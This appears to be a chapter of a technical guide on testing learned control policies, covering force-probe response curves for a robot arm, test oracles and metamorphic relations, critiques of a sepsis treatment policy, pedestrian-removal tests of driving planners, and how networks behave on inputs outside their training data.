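| Policy | Braking at 8 N (%) | Braking at 12 N (%) | Greatest depth in press simulation (mm) |
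|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-force | 36 | 28 | 14.9 |
| FiLM | 31 | 115 | 9.8 |
| FiLM, raw readings kept | 42 | 30 | 11.9 |
| FiLM, shuffled force | about 0 | about 0 | 57.2 |

The FiLM policy has a stopping threshold between 8 and 12 N. The raw-force policy has none in this range, and its braking weakens as the force rises. The held-out errors did not reveal this difference. Lee describes 12 N as beyond the demonstrated forces, but the expert aimed for forces between 8 and 15 N, so the description can be true only if the recorded forces fell well short of their targets.

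### The press simulation and the robot trials

Lee ran each policy in a closed-loop simulation in which the cup never sealed. The policy's descent commands pushed the cup deeper, and the force rose in proportion to the depth. The FiLM policy stopped in all six episodes. The raw-force policy stopped in four, and in the other two it was still descending when the simulation ended, with the force at up to 13.1 N. When Lee had the cup seal early instead, the raw-force policy stopped after only 0.5 mm, so its stopping depended mainly on the seal. The policy trained on shuffled force never stopped.

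The response curves correctly identified the better policy but predicted individual outcomes poorly. The raw-force policy stopped in four of the six episodes, even though none of the versions Lee examined cancelled more than 65 per cent of its descent at any force in the sweep. Versions from later in training responded more strongly to the static probes but stopped in only three episodes.

The simulated stack also seems to have been much softer than the real one. The reported depths and forces suggest a stiffness of about 1 N per millimetre or less, compared with about 5 N per millimetre for the real stack. Pressing 9.8 mm into the real stack would take about 49 N, so stopping at that depth in the simulation does not show that the policy would stop safely on the robot.

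On the real robot, the raw-force policy did not stop in any of its three attempts, and a separate safety system halted the arm at 15.4 to 18.7 N. A FiLM policy stopped without help in all nine attempts. These covered three stack heights, one of them absent from the training data. The peak force was at most 3.1 N in seven of the nine attempts, and 10.2 and 14.5 N in the other two.

### Why the robot stopped

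The FiLM policy on the robot was not the one in the table, so these results do not show that it stopped because it braked harder as the force rose. Lee had trained it separately, with the same design but a different starting point and an earlier calibration of the force numbers. Its braking rose only from 3 per cent at 8 N to 7 per cent at 10 N and 13 per cent at 12 N. The raw-force policy braked more at both 8 and 12 N, so a tester who chose between the two by their response curves would have picked the raw-force policy, which failed every time.

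Lee attributes the policy's success to a cautious approach it had learned. On a stack this stiff, the arm must stop within about 2 mm of contact to stay below 15 N, but the policy receives new observations only every 330 milliseconds. To travel no more than 2 mm in that time, the arm has to approach at 6 mm/s or less. At the expert's usual speeds, even the strongest braking would come too late if it began at contact. The policy therefore has to slow down before there is any contact force, which a sweep of the force input does not test.

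Lee's percentages also depend heavily on the descent speed. In one test with first-contact readings, the raw-force policy reduced its descent by 1.63 mm per step. This was 105 per cent of the commanded descent, enough to stop the arm, and implies an original descent of about 1.6 mm per step. In the 8 N probe, the policy reduced its descent by a similar amount, 1.41 mm per step, but this was only 36 per cent because the original descent was about 3.9 mm per step.

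The cautious approach does not fully explain the trials, because the raw-force policy learned from the same demonstrations and still failed. The added layer may have helped the other policy learn the approach, or that policy's response to the seal may have made the difference. Repeating the picks with the force numbers held constant could help distinguish these explanations. If the arm still stopped, its response to force could not be the reason it stopped.

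Lee also probed the raw-force and FiLM policies from the table on the real robot, with their observations frozen. At 12 N, the FiLM policy reduced its descent by 8.56 mm per step and the raw-force policy by 4.18 mm, which supports the claim that the FiLM policy brakes harder under high force. However, the raw-force policy's response grew as the force rose from 6 to 12 N, whereas in the recorded frames it had weakened between 8 and 12 N. The starting frames matter here, as they did in the drone's swap tests.

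A response curve is good evidence of how a policy's action depends on one input. To predict whether the machine will stop, the tester also needs to know how fast it approaches, how often it receives new observations and how quickly the force builds. The curve must also come from the exact policy that will run on the machine, since another policy of the same design may respond very differently.

Lee calls the robot trials a case study because they covered one task and one robot. The statistical claims rest on the offline tests, which used only six held-out episodes. The high-force probes on the robot covered three arm positions. The raw-force policy was tested at only one stack height, where the result was 0 of 3 against 3 of 3. Nine stops in nine attempts are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28 per cent.

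## Plausibility: what counts as a sensible response

A response curve describes what a policy does, but to judge whether the response is right, the tester needs another source for the correct answer. Software engineers call such a source a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. A program that sorts names has an easy oracle, because anyone can see whether the result is in alphabetical order, but a controller seldom does. For example, if a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead, two good drivers may brake quite differently and both stop safely.

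### Five sources for one answer

For this obstacle, a tester could get an expected response from any of five sources:

| Source | Expected response | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Braking of at least 4 m/s² | Leaves a wide range of acceptable answers |
| Written rule, such as a comfort limit | Braking of at most 3 m/s² | The car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |
| Reference controller | Braking of 11.2 m/s² | The tyres cannot grip that hard |
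| Expert judgement | Firm braking straight away | Experts differ, and "firm" is not a number |
| Relation between two outputs | Harder braking than with the obstacle 100 m away | Both responses may be far too weak |

Physical law is the most reliable of these. Stopping from 20 m/s within 50 m requires a deceleration of 20²/(2 · 50) = 4 m/s². If the car starts braking half a second late, it has only 40 m left and needs 5 m/s². Ordinary tyres on a dry road allow about 9 m/s², so a reasonable test would accept anything from 5 to 9 m/s². Physics provides no basis for preferring one value in that range, or for deciding matters of taste, such as how quickly to speed up on an empty road.

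Written rules are easy to check, but they are usually designed for ordinary conditions. A limit of 3 m/s² makes sense for everyday driving but causes a crash here.

A reference controller gives a number for every input, including inputs for which nobody has checked it. With the values used so far, the Intelligent Driver Model gives:

`s* = 2 + 20·1.5 + 20·20 / (2·sqrt(1·2)) ≈ 173.4 m`

`acceleration = 1 − (20/30)^4 − (173.4/50)^2 ≈ −11.2 m/s²`

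Of the formula's 11.2 m/s² of braking, the closing speed accounts for 8 and the following distance of 32 m adds another 4, while the pull towards the desired speed subtracts 0.8. No ordinary car can brake that hard, although braking hard early to brake gently later is a reasonable strategy in a traffic simulation. If the test required a value within 1 m/s² of the formula's, it would fail a policy that brakes at 6 m/s² and stops with 17 m to spare. A tester who had checked the formula only at 100 m, where it gives a sensible 2.2 m/s², would have missed this problem.

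### Relations that reveal avoidable failures

Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced in 1998, checks how two outputs relate, so the tester needn't know the right answer for either. CheckList's invariance and directional tests work this way. However, a relation can hold between two bad answers. A policy that brakes at 0.1 m/s² when the obstacle is 100 m away and at 0.2 m/s² when it is 50 m away satisfies the relation in the table but still crashes.

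*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses relations between situations to separate failures that a policy could have avoided from failures that no policy could. A crash doesn't prove that a policy made a mistake, because the crash may have been unavoidable. The method compares a situation with one that is certainly easier. In a simple highway game, for example, removing a car ahead makes a situation easier, because any series of actions that avoided a crash before still avoids one. If the policy survives the harder situation but crashes in the easier one, it must have made a mistake.

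The experiments tested well-trained policies in three games. In the highway game, with the random behaviour of the traffic fixed, exact computation showed that the generated situations contained 79.8 avoidable failures on average. The relation found 71.2 of them. A simpler rule, that the policy should choose the same action in the easier situation as in the harder one, found only 40.3. It misses every failure in which the policy starts with the same action and goes wrong later. Treating every crash as a mistake wrongly counts unavoidable crashes, which made up at least half of the crashes in a moon-landing game.

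The method runs the policy until it succeeds or fails, so it is a closed-loop test. It also depends on the supposedly easier situation being easier. In the highway game, the other cars keep their lanes and speeds, so removing one cannot create a new danger. On a real road it could, because another driver might move into the empty space.

### Direction rules for a heating controller

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, wrote rules for learned controllers that choose a building's temperature setting every 15 minutes. The setting must be below the room's temperature if the room is too warm, and above it if the room is too cold. They left the size of the correction to the controller because it depends on the weather. For example, if a room is half a degree too warm but already cooling fast, the lowest setting would soon make it too cold. They could not write a rule about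 the setting for a room that was already comfortable, so they used a learned model of the building to estimate how often the room would stay comfortable.

The original controller searched at random for a good setting and could choose either the highest or the lowest one for the same weather. An and colleagues replaced it with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in a setting. Each end point, or leaf, handles a known range of inputs, so a program can check the leaves one by one instead of sampling inputs.

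The tree for Pittsburgh had 599 leaves, and none broke a direction rule. The tree for Tucson had 1,646, of which 88 failed to warm a cold room. The researchers changed the setting in each of those 88 to the middle of the comfort range. In a simulated January, the Pittsburgh tree saved 150 kWh and the Tucson tree saved 72 kWh compared with the building's standard controller, while the best earlier method saved 130 and 33 kWh. At least in simulation, then, the trees could follow the rules and still perform well.

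An and colleagues describe the direction check as a 100 per cent guarantee, but their algorithm as printed checks only leaves whose whole temperature range is uncomfortable. If comfort begins at 20 °C, a leaf that handles rooms from 19 to 21 °C would not be checked, even if its setting were 18 °C.

### Rules for an agent that plans ahead

Some controllers predict the consequences of several actions before choosing one, which gives the tester more to check. Also in 2022, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues adapted CheckList to such an agent in *Beyond Value*. The agent plays a strategy game in which two sides buy buildings that produce troops, which march along two lanes to attack the enemy's bases. It uses a learned model of the game to predict what would follow each purchase.

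Their tests apply to these predictions. A static state rule concerns a single predicted situation. For example, a side can't have troops of a certain type without a building that produces them. A transition rule compares a situation with the one predicted to follow it, as in "a base never regains health". A symmetry rule requires the predictions to swap when the two lanes or the two players are swapped.

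The agent won 80 to 90 per cent of its games against a range of opponents. Its developers examined one game it lost, in which it had made 103,520 predictions about what would happen next. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, one of the enemy's bases regained more than 5 of its 2,000 health points, which breaks a basic rule of the game. The same check on the agent's own base in that lane found 2,403 violations. A wrong prediction need not lead to a wrong purchase, and a lost game may contain more errors than usual. Still, nobody could tell from the win rate that the agent's model broke this rule so often.

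Lam and colleagues then asked seven graduate students to write rules. All had taken a course in reinforcement learning, but none had seen the game. After half an hour of instruction, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing 126 rules. The researchers judged 98 of these sound, meaning that they follow from the rules of the game. Another 12 described what usually happens, so a violation would be a reason to investigate. The remaining 16, about one in eight, were wrong, and a violation would reveal nothing about the agent. Mistaken rules are harder to recognise in driving or medicine than in this game, where the researchers could settle any doubt by consulting exact rules.

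### Doctors inspect a sepsis policy

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but the best doses for a particular patient are unknown. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London and their partners published the AI Clinician, a policy trained by reinforcement learning on hospital records. Every four hours it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of the two treatments. Its reward in training depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days later.

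Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built their own version of the controller and plotted its recommendations for one patient. The policy recommended no treatment even while the patient's mean blood pressure stayed below the usual target of 65 mmHg for hours. They also pointed to an odd result in the original paper, where a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors.

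The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that their critics had trained a different model on a small part of the data, and that one patient was weak evidence. They added that the real doctors had also let that patient's blood pressure stay around 50 mmHg for over ten hours with little extra treatment. They also pointed out that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve such readings can make long-term survival worse.

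They explained the no-treatment policy's odd score by noting that the evaluation estimates a policy's value from patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. For the no-treatment policy, those are the healthiest patients. This is a good explanation, but it means that the method can rank a bad policy above the doctors. The AI Clinician's own high score came from the same method. Komorowski and colleagues answer that the AI Clinician gives more vasopressors than doctors do, so it can't have gained from the same bias.

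Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, avoided the dispute over versions by replicating the AI Clinician from its published code. They looked for states in which it recommended rare and aggressive treatment, then compared the recommendations with patients' medical notes. One such state, in which almost all readings were normal, occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors most often gave a small amount of fluid and no vasopressors in this state, while the policy recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor. One of the patients was recovering well from heart surgery, and the extra fluid would probably have increased the risk of fluid on the lungs.

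The recommendation was based on six patients, all of whom received the aggressive treatment and survived. Of the 161 patients who received the common treatment, 148 survived, or 92 per cent. If the two treatments were equally effective, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance that all six patients survived. Many other recommendations were also based on few cases. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, doctors had taken it about six times per state on average. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended them in 87.

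Ji and colleagues also simulated patients with the model from which the policy had learned. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors before they leave intensive care, but 53 per cent of simulated survivors left while still on the drugs, compared with 5 per cent in the training records. The developers had checked this model by comparing averages, and simulated stays lasted 14.5 steps on average, against 14.4 for real ones. But the spread of lengths was very different, because far too many simulated stays ended almost at once.

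*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later turned doctors' concerns into rules and applied them to the whole dataset. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were among the researchers. The rules defined four hazardous decisions, one of which was to give no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, much as in Jeter and colleagues' example. The AI Clinician made three of the four less often than the doctors did, and the difference for the fourth was not statistically significant. When the researchers retrained it with a penalty for hazardous decisions, its total fell to 12 per cent below the doctors'. That improvement is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the system was trained to follow the same rules that were used to test it.

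The doctors themselves made the decision that is hazardous under the experts' rule in 54 per cent of the 29,089 cases of very low pressure. They may have had good reasons that are not in the data, such as a patient who was otherwise well. Either way, a tester who treats the doctors' decisions as correct would disagree with one who uses the experts' rule in more than half of these cases.

### When a surprising action may be better

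Researchers can't try out an unproven policy on patients, so they often compare its choices with those of doctors. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often its policy agrees with the doctor's recorded choice. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) checks that sicker patients receive more treatment, as they do in practice. Its policy can't recommend vasopressors in a state where no doctor gave them, so this restriction accounts for some of its agreement with doctors.

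If a test requires agreement with the expert, a policy that departs from the expert's choices fails even when its own choices are better. *Smart Imitator* describes sepsis policies that follow the doctors' general pattern but give more vasopressors, and cites clinical trials in support of the higher use. Ji and colleagues had found the same departure from normal practice and traced it to a handful of patients. To tell whether such a recommendation is an improvement or an accident of small numbers, the tester has to check how many patients support it and whether there is independent evidence from trials. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that policies may recommend rare actions where the data offer least support, so surprising recommendations deserve particular suspicion.

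Asking experts to judge each recommendation has limits too. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin and showed them recommendations the researchers had made up. The doctors would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, which were extreme doses, and 29 per cent of the safe ones. They may have been right to refuse some of the safe doses, since a safe dose isn't always the best one. But a policy that improved on normal practice would probably meet similar resistance.

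A sensible compromise is to investigate surprising actions, as with violations of the 12 rules about what usually happens in the strategy game. Actions that break a physical limit or a firm safety rule should still fail outright.

### Removing the pedestrian

The opposite mistake is to accept an action because it looks right. A car that stays clear of a pedestrian may have responded to the pedestrian, or it may have been going to stop anyway. Causal confusion can lead to the second case. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) tested six published driving policies by editing pedestrians out of real camera frames.

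Each policy plans a path from camera images and the car's own motion. The researchers cut one pedestrian out of the images, filled the hole with artificial background, and compared the 2.5-second paths planned with and without the pedestrian. As a control, they also made an edit that kept the pedestrian but darkened the image, tinted it blue and added noise. The effect of this edit indicates how far a plan moves for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian. A separate detection program found the pedestrian in every original frame, in 8.5 per cent of frames after removal, and in 90 per cent after the control edit.

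The main test used 246 scenes from Singapore. In most of them the car was stationary, so staying still was usually right whether or not the policy took the pedestrian into account. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated each scene with the speed input changed to 4 and 8 m/s, which gave 4,428 combinations of scene, policy and speed. In 787 of these, the path the policy planned without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where the pedestrian went next. They counted a response as genuine avoidance if the pedestrian's presence shifted the plan by at least 0.5 m on average and increased the average clearance by at least 0.5 m. Only 15 of the 787 responses (1.9 per cent) met both criteria. For every policy, the median change in clearance was 3 cm or less.

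At the recorded speeds, a response also had to be larger than the policy's response to darkening. The researchers did not apply this condition at the other two speeds because they had no darkened plans there. Applying it could only have lowered the count.

On a separate set of frames from Boston and Singapore, removing the pedestrian moved the plans less than half as far as darkening the image did. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since darkening alters the whole image and a careful driver might well slow down at night. But caution can't explain why three of the policies planned to go 12 to 37 per cent faster on the darkened frames.

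The editing could also affect the plans. When the researchers pasted filled-in patches onto empty road, the plans moved 5 to 17 per cent as much as they did when a pedestrian disappeared, which is too little to change the main result. The altered speeds are a bigger concern. An image taken from a waiting car may not fit a speed of 8 m/s, especially for policies that receive several frames in a row, and the pedestrian might not have stepped in front of a moving car. The rate was the same at the recorded speeds, with one genuine avoidance in 53 cases, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent.

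The test was also open loop. Each policy planned once from each frame, whereas on the road it would plan again a moment later and might brake then. The result is good evidence that these plans hardly depended on the pedestrian, but it does not show how many pedestrians the cars would hit.

The Boston and Singapore frames also help explain why some of the policies looked safe. The table gives the length of each policy's planned path as a multiple of the human driver's, and the percentage of plans that collided with the pedestrian's recorded path at 8 m/s:

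| Policy | Planned distance (human = 1) | Collisions, pedestrian visible (%) | Collisions, pedestrian removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1 | 29.8 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5 | 36.6 |

DiffusionDrive's planned path seldom reached the pedestrian, but it would have avoided the same spot almost as often with the pedestrian edited out. It planned to drive only half as far as the human driver did. A developer who later trained it to keep up with traffic could remove this protection without noticing. SimLingo learned to drive in a simulator, so its poor result may partly reflect the change to real images.

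Ordinary scores did not show any of this. Removing the pedestrian changed one of them, the average distance between the planned and human paths, by at most 7 cm. AutoVLA ranked first of the six on the NAVSIM score over all 783 Singapore scenes, but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether their findings would hold in another city. They made seven predictions from 88 Boston frames before analysing 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Four predictions held, including the order of the policies by planned distance, but many of the exact values changed. Fourteen frames were enough to establish that darkening moved every policy's plan further than removing the pedestrian did, but a tester may need hundreds to determine whether a policy responds to danger, because few frames contain a pedestrian who requires a response.

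## Inputs outside the training data

A large set of driving recordings includes a few pedestrians stepping into the road. Other inputs never occur in the recordings, so the policy has no example of how to respond to them. A held-out test set from the same source lacks the same inputs, so testers use designed inputs to see how the policy responds.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

Suppose the car-following recordings contain gaps of 2 to 60 m and speeds of 0 to 30 m/s, and that every car slower than 10 m/s was in a queue with a gap of at most 20 m. Each row of this table is a probe for a different kind of unfamiliar input:

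| Kind of input | Situation | Gap (m), speed and closing speed (m/s) | Expected response (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Catching up fast with a slower car | 40, 20, 10 | Braking of at least 1.25 |
| New combination | Slow car, next car far ahead | 55, 5, 0 | Acceleration of at least 0.5 |
| Beyond the recorded range | Empty road | 200, 20, 0 | Acceleration of 0.3 to 1 |
| Infeasible | Overlapping cars | −0.5, 0, 0 | No acceleration |

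Rare inputs occur in the recordings, perhaps in one frame in 10,000, but mistakes on them barely affect the average error that training minimises. Collecting more data of the same kind may help only a little. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tried to estimate other cars' future positions from the internal values of a cloned driving policy. Training on more scenes made these estimates much more accurate for cars going straight, which dominate the data, but helped far less for cars turning or reversing.

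In a new combination, each value appears in the training data, but the values never appear together. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes new combinations from values outside the recorded range. If a robot's position and goal are both familiar, the policy may be able to join pieces of recorded movement, but there may be no such pieces if the goal lies outside the recordings.

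An infeasible input is one that the physical system could never produce, even if each of its values is ordinary. For example, Lichtlé and colleagues' policy receives the car's speed over the past half second. Speeds of 10 and 20 m/s are both normal, but a history that jumps from one to the other within a tenth of a second is infeasible because no car can accelerate at 100 m/s².

### Estimating the distance from the training data

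With only a few inputs, the tester can measure how far a probe lies from the nearest training example. Dividing each difference by that input's standard deviation σ puts metres and metres per second on a common scale:

`distance(x) = smallest value over all examples i of sqrt( Σ_j ((x_j − x_ij) / σ_j)² )`

If the standard deviations are 12 m for the gap and 6 m/s for the speed, the empty-road probe is (200 − 60)/12 ≈ 11.7 units from the data. The slow car is about 0.8 units away, because the recordings may include a car at 10 m/s with the same gap. The overlapping cars are 0.2 units away, and the rare input is almost zero units away.

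This distance therefore picks out the empty road but misses the other three. To find rare inputs, the tester can count the training examples within a small radius of each input. A new combination lies in an empty region, possibly a narrow one, between recorded examples. Only a rule about the physical system, such as "a gap cannot be negative", identifies an infeasible input.

Pixel-by-pixel distance between camera images is a poor way to measure how far an input is from the training data, since moving the camera slightly can change almost every pixel. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) instead trained a small network to tell training examples from test examples. They scored each test set by the average probability that this network gave to the correct answer. The score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the network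 can always tell them apart. Because the score describes a whole set of inputs, it cannot show how far a single probe is from the training data.

For a single image, the tester can compare the values that a network computes internally with those it computes for the training images. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, did this for a robot that grasps a cup, and labelled an image unfamiliar if its similarity to every training image fell below a threshold. The method flagged all seven altered scenes with a threshold of 0.9, but only two with a threshold of 0.75. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a related method that works while the robot is moving and steers it back when the network's internal values leave the region covered by the demonstrations.

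A controller's internal values do not always show that an input differs from the training data. The drone policy that copied its last command hardly responded to its camera, so its later layers might give nearly the same values for a new forest as for a familiar one.

### What determines the output

Outside the data, the output depends largely on what kind of function the engineer trained. Take a policy that learned from the Intelligent Driver Model at gaps of up to 60 m, and give it the empty-road probe at 20 m/s. The table shows idealised answers for different kinds of model:

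| Model | Behaviour beyond 60 m | Acceleration at 200 m (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| The formula itself | Rises slowly towards a limit | +0.8 |
| Network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) | Continues along a straight line | +1.8 |
| Network of saturating units | Levels off | Perhaps +0.5 to +0.6 |
| Decision tree | Repeats its last value | +0.5 |
| Network that drifts to a constant | Approaches the average recorded action | About 0 |

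A ReLU network is made of straight pieces, so its output must eventually follow a straight line as the input moves outward in any direction. Xu and colleagues showed that this happens almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines fitted to the outputs explained over 99 per cent of the variation. They also proved that the output of a very wide two-layer network approaches a straight line in every direction away from the origin. Such a network extrapolates well if the correct function is also linear and the training data cover enough directions. It fails on curves such as squares and square roots.

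The car-following formula gives acceleration as a curved function of the gap. At a gap of 60 m, the acceleration is 0.52 m/s² and the slope is 0.0095 m/s² per metre. Extending that slope in a straight line for another 140 m, to a gap of 200 m, adds 1.3 m/s², which gives the 1.8 m/s² in the table.

A small error in the slope matters more than the curve does. If the network's slope is wrong by 0.01 m/s² per metre over the last 10 m of the data, its average error there is only 0.05 m/s², the same as the example network's held-out error. By 200 m the error grows to 1.5 m/s², so the network could output an acceleration anywhere from 0.3 to 3.3 m/s² on an empty road.

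Saturating units, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), have outputs that level off for large inputs. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that the output of a tanh network far from the data approaches a constant that depends on the direction. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a fixed average and spread, has a similar effect on ReLU networks. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded, and reports experiments in which small networks behaved the same way. Bounded outputs prevent extreme commands, but the value at which the output levels off may still be wrong.

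A decision tree sends every gap above its highest threshold to the same leaf. If that leaf covers recorded gaps of 55 to 60 m, the tree also outputs their average acceleration for an empty road. A random forest averages many trees, so its predictions also stay within the range of the recorded accelerations, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) adds that they stay close to the values of the nearest training examples. A forest trained on drivers who never braked harder than 3 m/s² therefore cannot brake dangerously hard, at 20 m/s² for example, but it also cannot brake at 6 m/s² when an emergency requires it.

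Kang and colleagues found that the outputs of deep networks for images and text drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data, for example through added noise. This constant was often close to the single output that gives the lowest average training error when the input is ignored. For a controller trained with squared error, that output is the average action in the training data. In car following, the average acceleration is close to zero, so a policy that drifted this way would coast. Coasting is fairly harmless on an empty road but dangerous behind a stopped car.

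Their explanation is that unfamiliar patterns produce weak signals in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants determine the output. The drift had exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. They left imitation learning and reinforcement learning to later work. The drift is consistent with Xu and colleagues' straight lines because the two involve different kinds of input. A gap of 200 m is larger than any in the training data, whereas a noisy image can have pixel values of ordinary size in an unfamiliar pattern.

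Engineers can also build in a rule for extrapolating. Jung and colleagues' policy finds a recorded example, the anchor, and treats the new input as the anchor plus a difference. For instance, it would treat a gap of 80 m, which is beyond the recorded range, as 55 m plus 25 m. The recordings contain gaps of 55 m and pairs of gaps that differ by 25 m, so only the combination is new. In five simulated robot tasks with unfamiliar goals, this policy succeeded 79 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for an ordinary policy of the same kind.

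Jung and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a low training error limits the error at unfamiliar goals. They therefore use held-out error to choose between trained policies. To judge which goals are safe, they check whether each new difference resembles those in training. Held-out error is informative here because of the assumptions, mainly that the anchor and the difference combine in a simple way.

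### What current robot policies do

He et al. tested a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They trained it on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place, and left out a square in the middle of the workspace. When they put the cup between recorded places, the policy replayed one of the recorded sequences almost exactly instead of blending the neighbouring ones, much as a decision tree would repeat a stored value. It did so even when they replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog, although they kept the view from the robot's wrist camera. Thirty demonstrations is very few, and He et al. suggest that policies trained on much larger sets may generalise.

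Larger policies can also repeat familiar movements when they should adapt. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested six simulated robot policies that follow written instructions. In one task, a mug's weight rose from 16.5 g to 186.1 g and the mug looked full of coffee. Most of the policies lifted heavier objects the same way they had lifted the originals, and success rates fell. Three did change their movements, but they were responding to the new wording or the changed pixels. People lift heavier objects more slowly, and none of the policies did.

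### Game-playing agents in states they had never visited

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts states by whether an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent reaches when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the starting point used in training.

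The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the future score for each possible move and choose the move with the highest estimate. They played Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player scores by travelling along 88 line segments while avoiding five enemies. Training games always began from the same position, and the game had no randomness.

Witty and colleagues created off-policy states by letting a human or another agent play the first part of a game, or by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. They created unreachable states by rebuilding the game so they could edit it. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a segment, marked one to four segments as already filled, or started the player somewhere else. The agent then played on from the altered state, so these were closed-loop tests.

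In one example, filling a single segment cut the agent's score to about a tenth, even though the agent was closer to finishing the level. The worst results came from filling segments and moving the starting position. The agent often stood still until an enemy caught it. Its estimates of its future score were consistently too high in off-policy and unreachable states, so they gave no warning. The agent performed worse in states whose internal values were further from those of the training states.

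The altered games might have been harder, so the researchers trained a new agent on each version. These agents scored 77 per cent of the original agent's normal score with filled segments and 90 per cent with a new starting position, so good play was possible in both. With enemies removed, the new agent scored only 14 per cent. That game should be easier, so the low score probably reflects poor training and is weak evidence of what score was possible.

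Starting each training game with 50 random actions nearly doubled the score in the unreachable states. One explanation, from *Explore-Go* (2024), is that an agent that trains on more of the states it can reach has fewer accidental patterns to rely on, which also helps it in states it cannot reach. Witty and colleagues studied only one game, and its lack of randomness makes it unusually easy to succeed by memorising moves.

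Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness more widely in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They altered Atari games, mostly in ways that should make them easier, such as stopping all the traffic in a game about crossing a road. About 130 people also played, and on average they did better on 13 of the 15 altered games. The strongest type of agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. The researchers picked these 15 partly because most agents did badly on them, so the losses overstate the effect of a typical change. Every type of agent also did worse on a broader set of about 30 variations, although IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert humans.

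When Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles at random from simulated driving scenes, their policies drove worse, although less traffic should have made driving easier. The policies had apparently learned to rely partly on the other cars as cues.

Performance also drops sharply on robot benchmarks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that success rates above 90 per cent on a popular set of robot tasks largely reflect memorised responses. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 14 current policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated trials. The two trials in a pair were identical until something changed in one of them, such as the position of the target or the camera. These changes lowered success rates by 11 to 26 percentage points. With the change, policies failed 21 to 56 per cent of the trials they had completed without it.

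### From one probe to a conclusion

A tester who sees a bad response to an unfamiliar input may conclude that the policy cannot cope with unfamiliar situations. That conclusion rests on four premises:

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The policy gives this action at this input | The probe, run on the exact policy in use |
| The deployed system can meet this input | Sensor specifications, physics or driving logs |
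| Nearby inputs get similar actions | More probes around it, or a proven bound |
| The policy handles other unfamiliar inputs by the same rule | Probes of other kinds, or knowledge of how the model extrapolates |

A single probe shows only how the controller responds to the tested input. For example, the policy g from earlier matches the car-following formula for gaps up to 60 m and brakes increasingly hard beyond that. At a gap of 200 m and a speed of 20 m/s, g brakes at 2.0 m/s². A correctly run probe establishes this response, but only for the exact policy tested, as the force-sensing robot example showed.

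To show that the car can encounter this input, the tester needs to know that the car's sensor reports an empty road as 200 m. Without knowing this, the tester can't tell whether the braking would ever occur in practice. It is harder to show that an input can occur when it depends on the policy's own behaviour. A cautious policy may never come within 5 m of another car at 30 m/s by itself, but another driver could cut in and create that gap.

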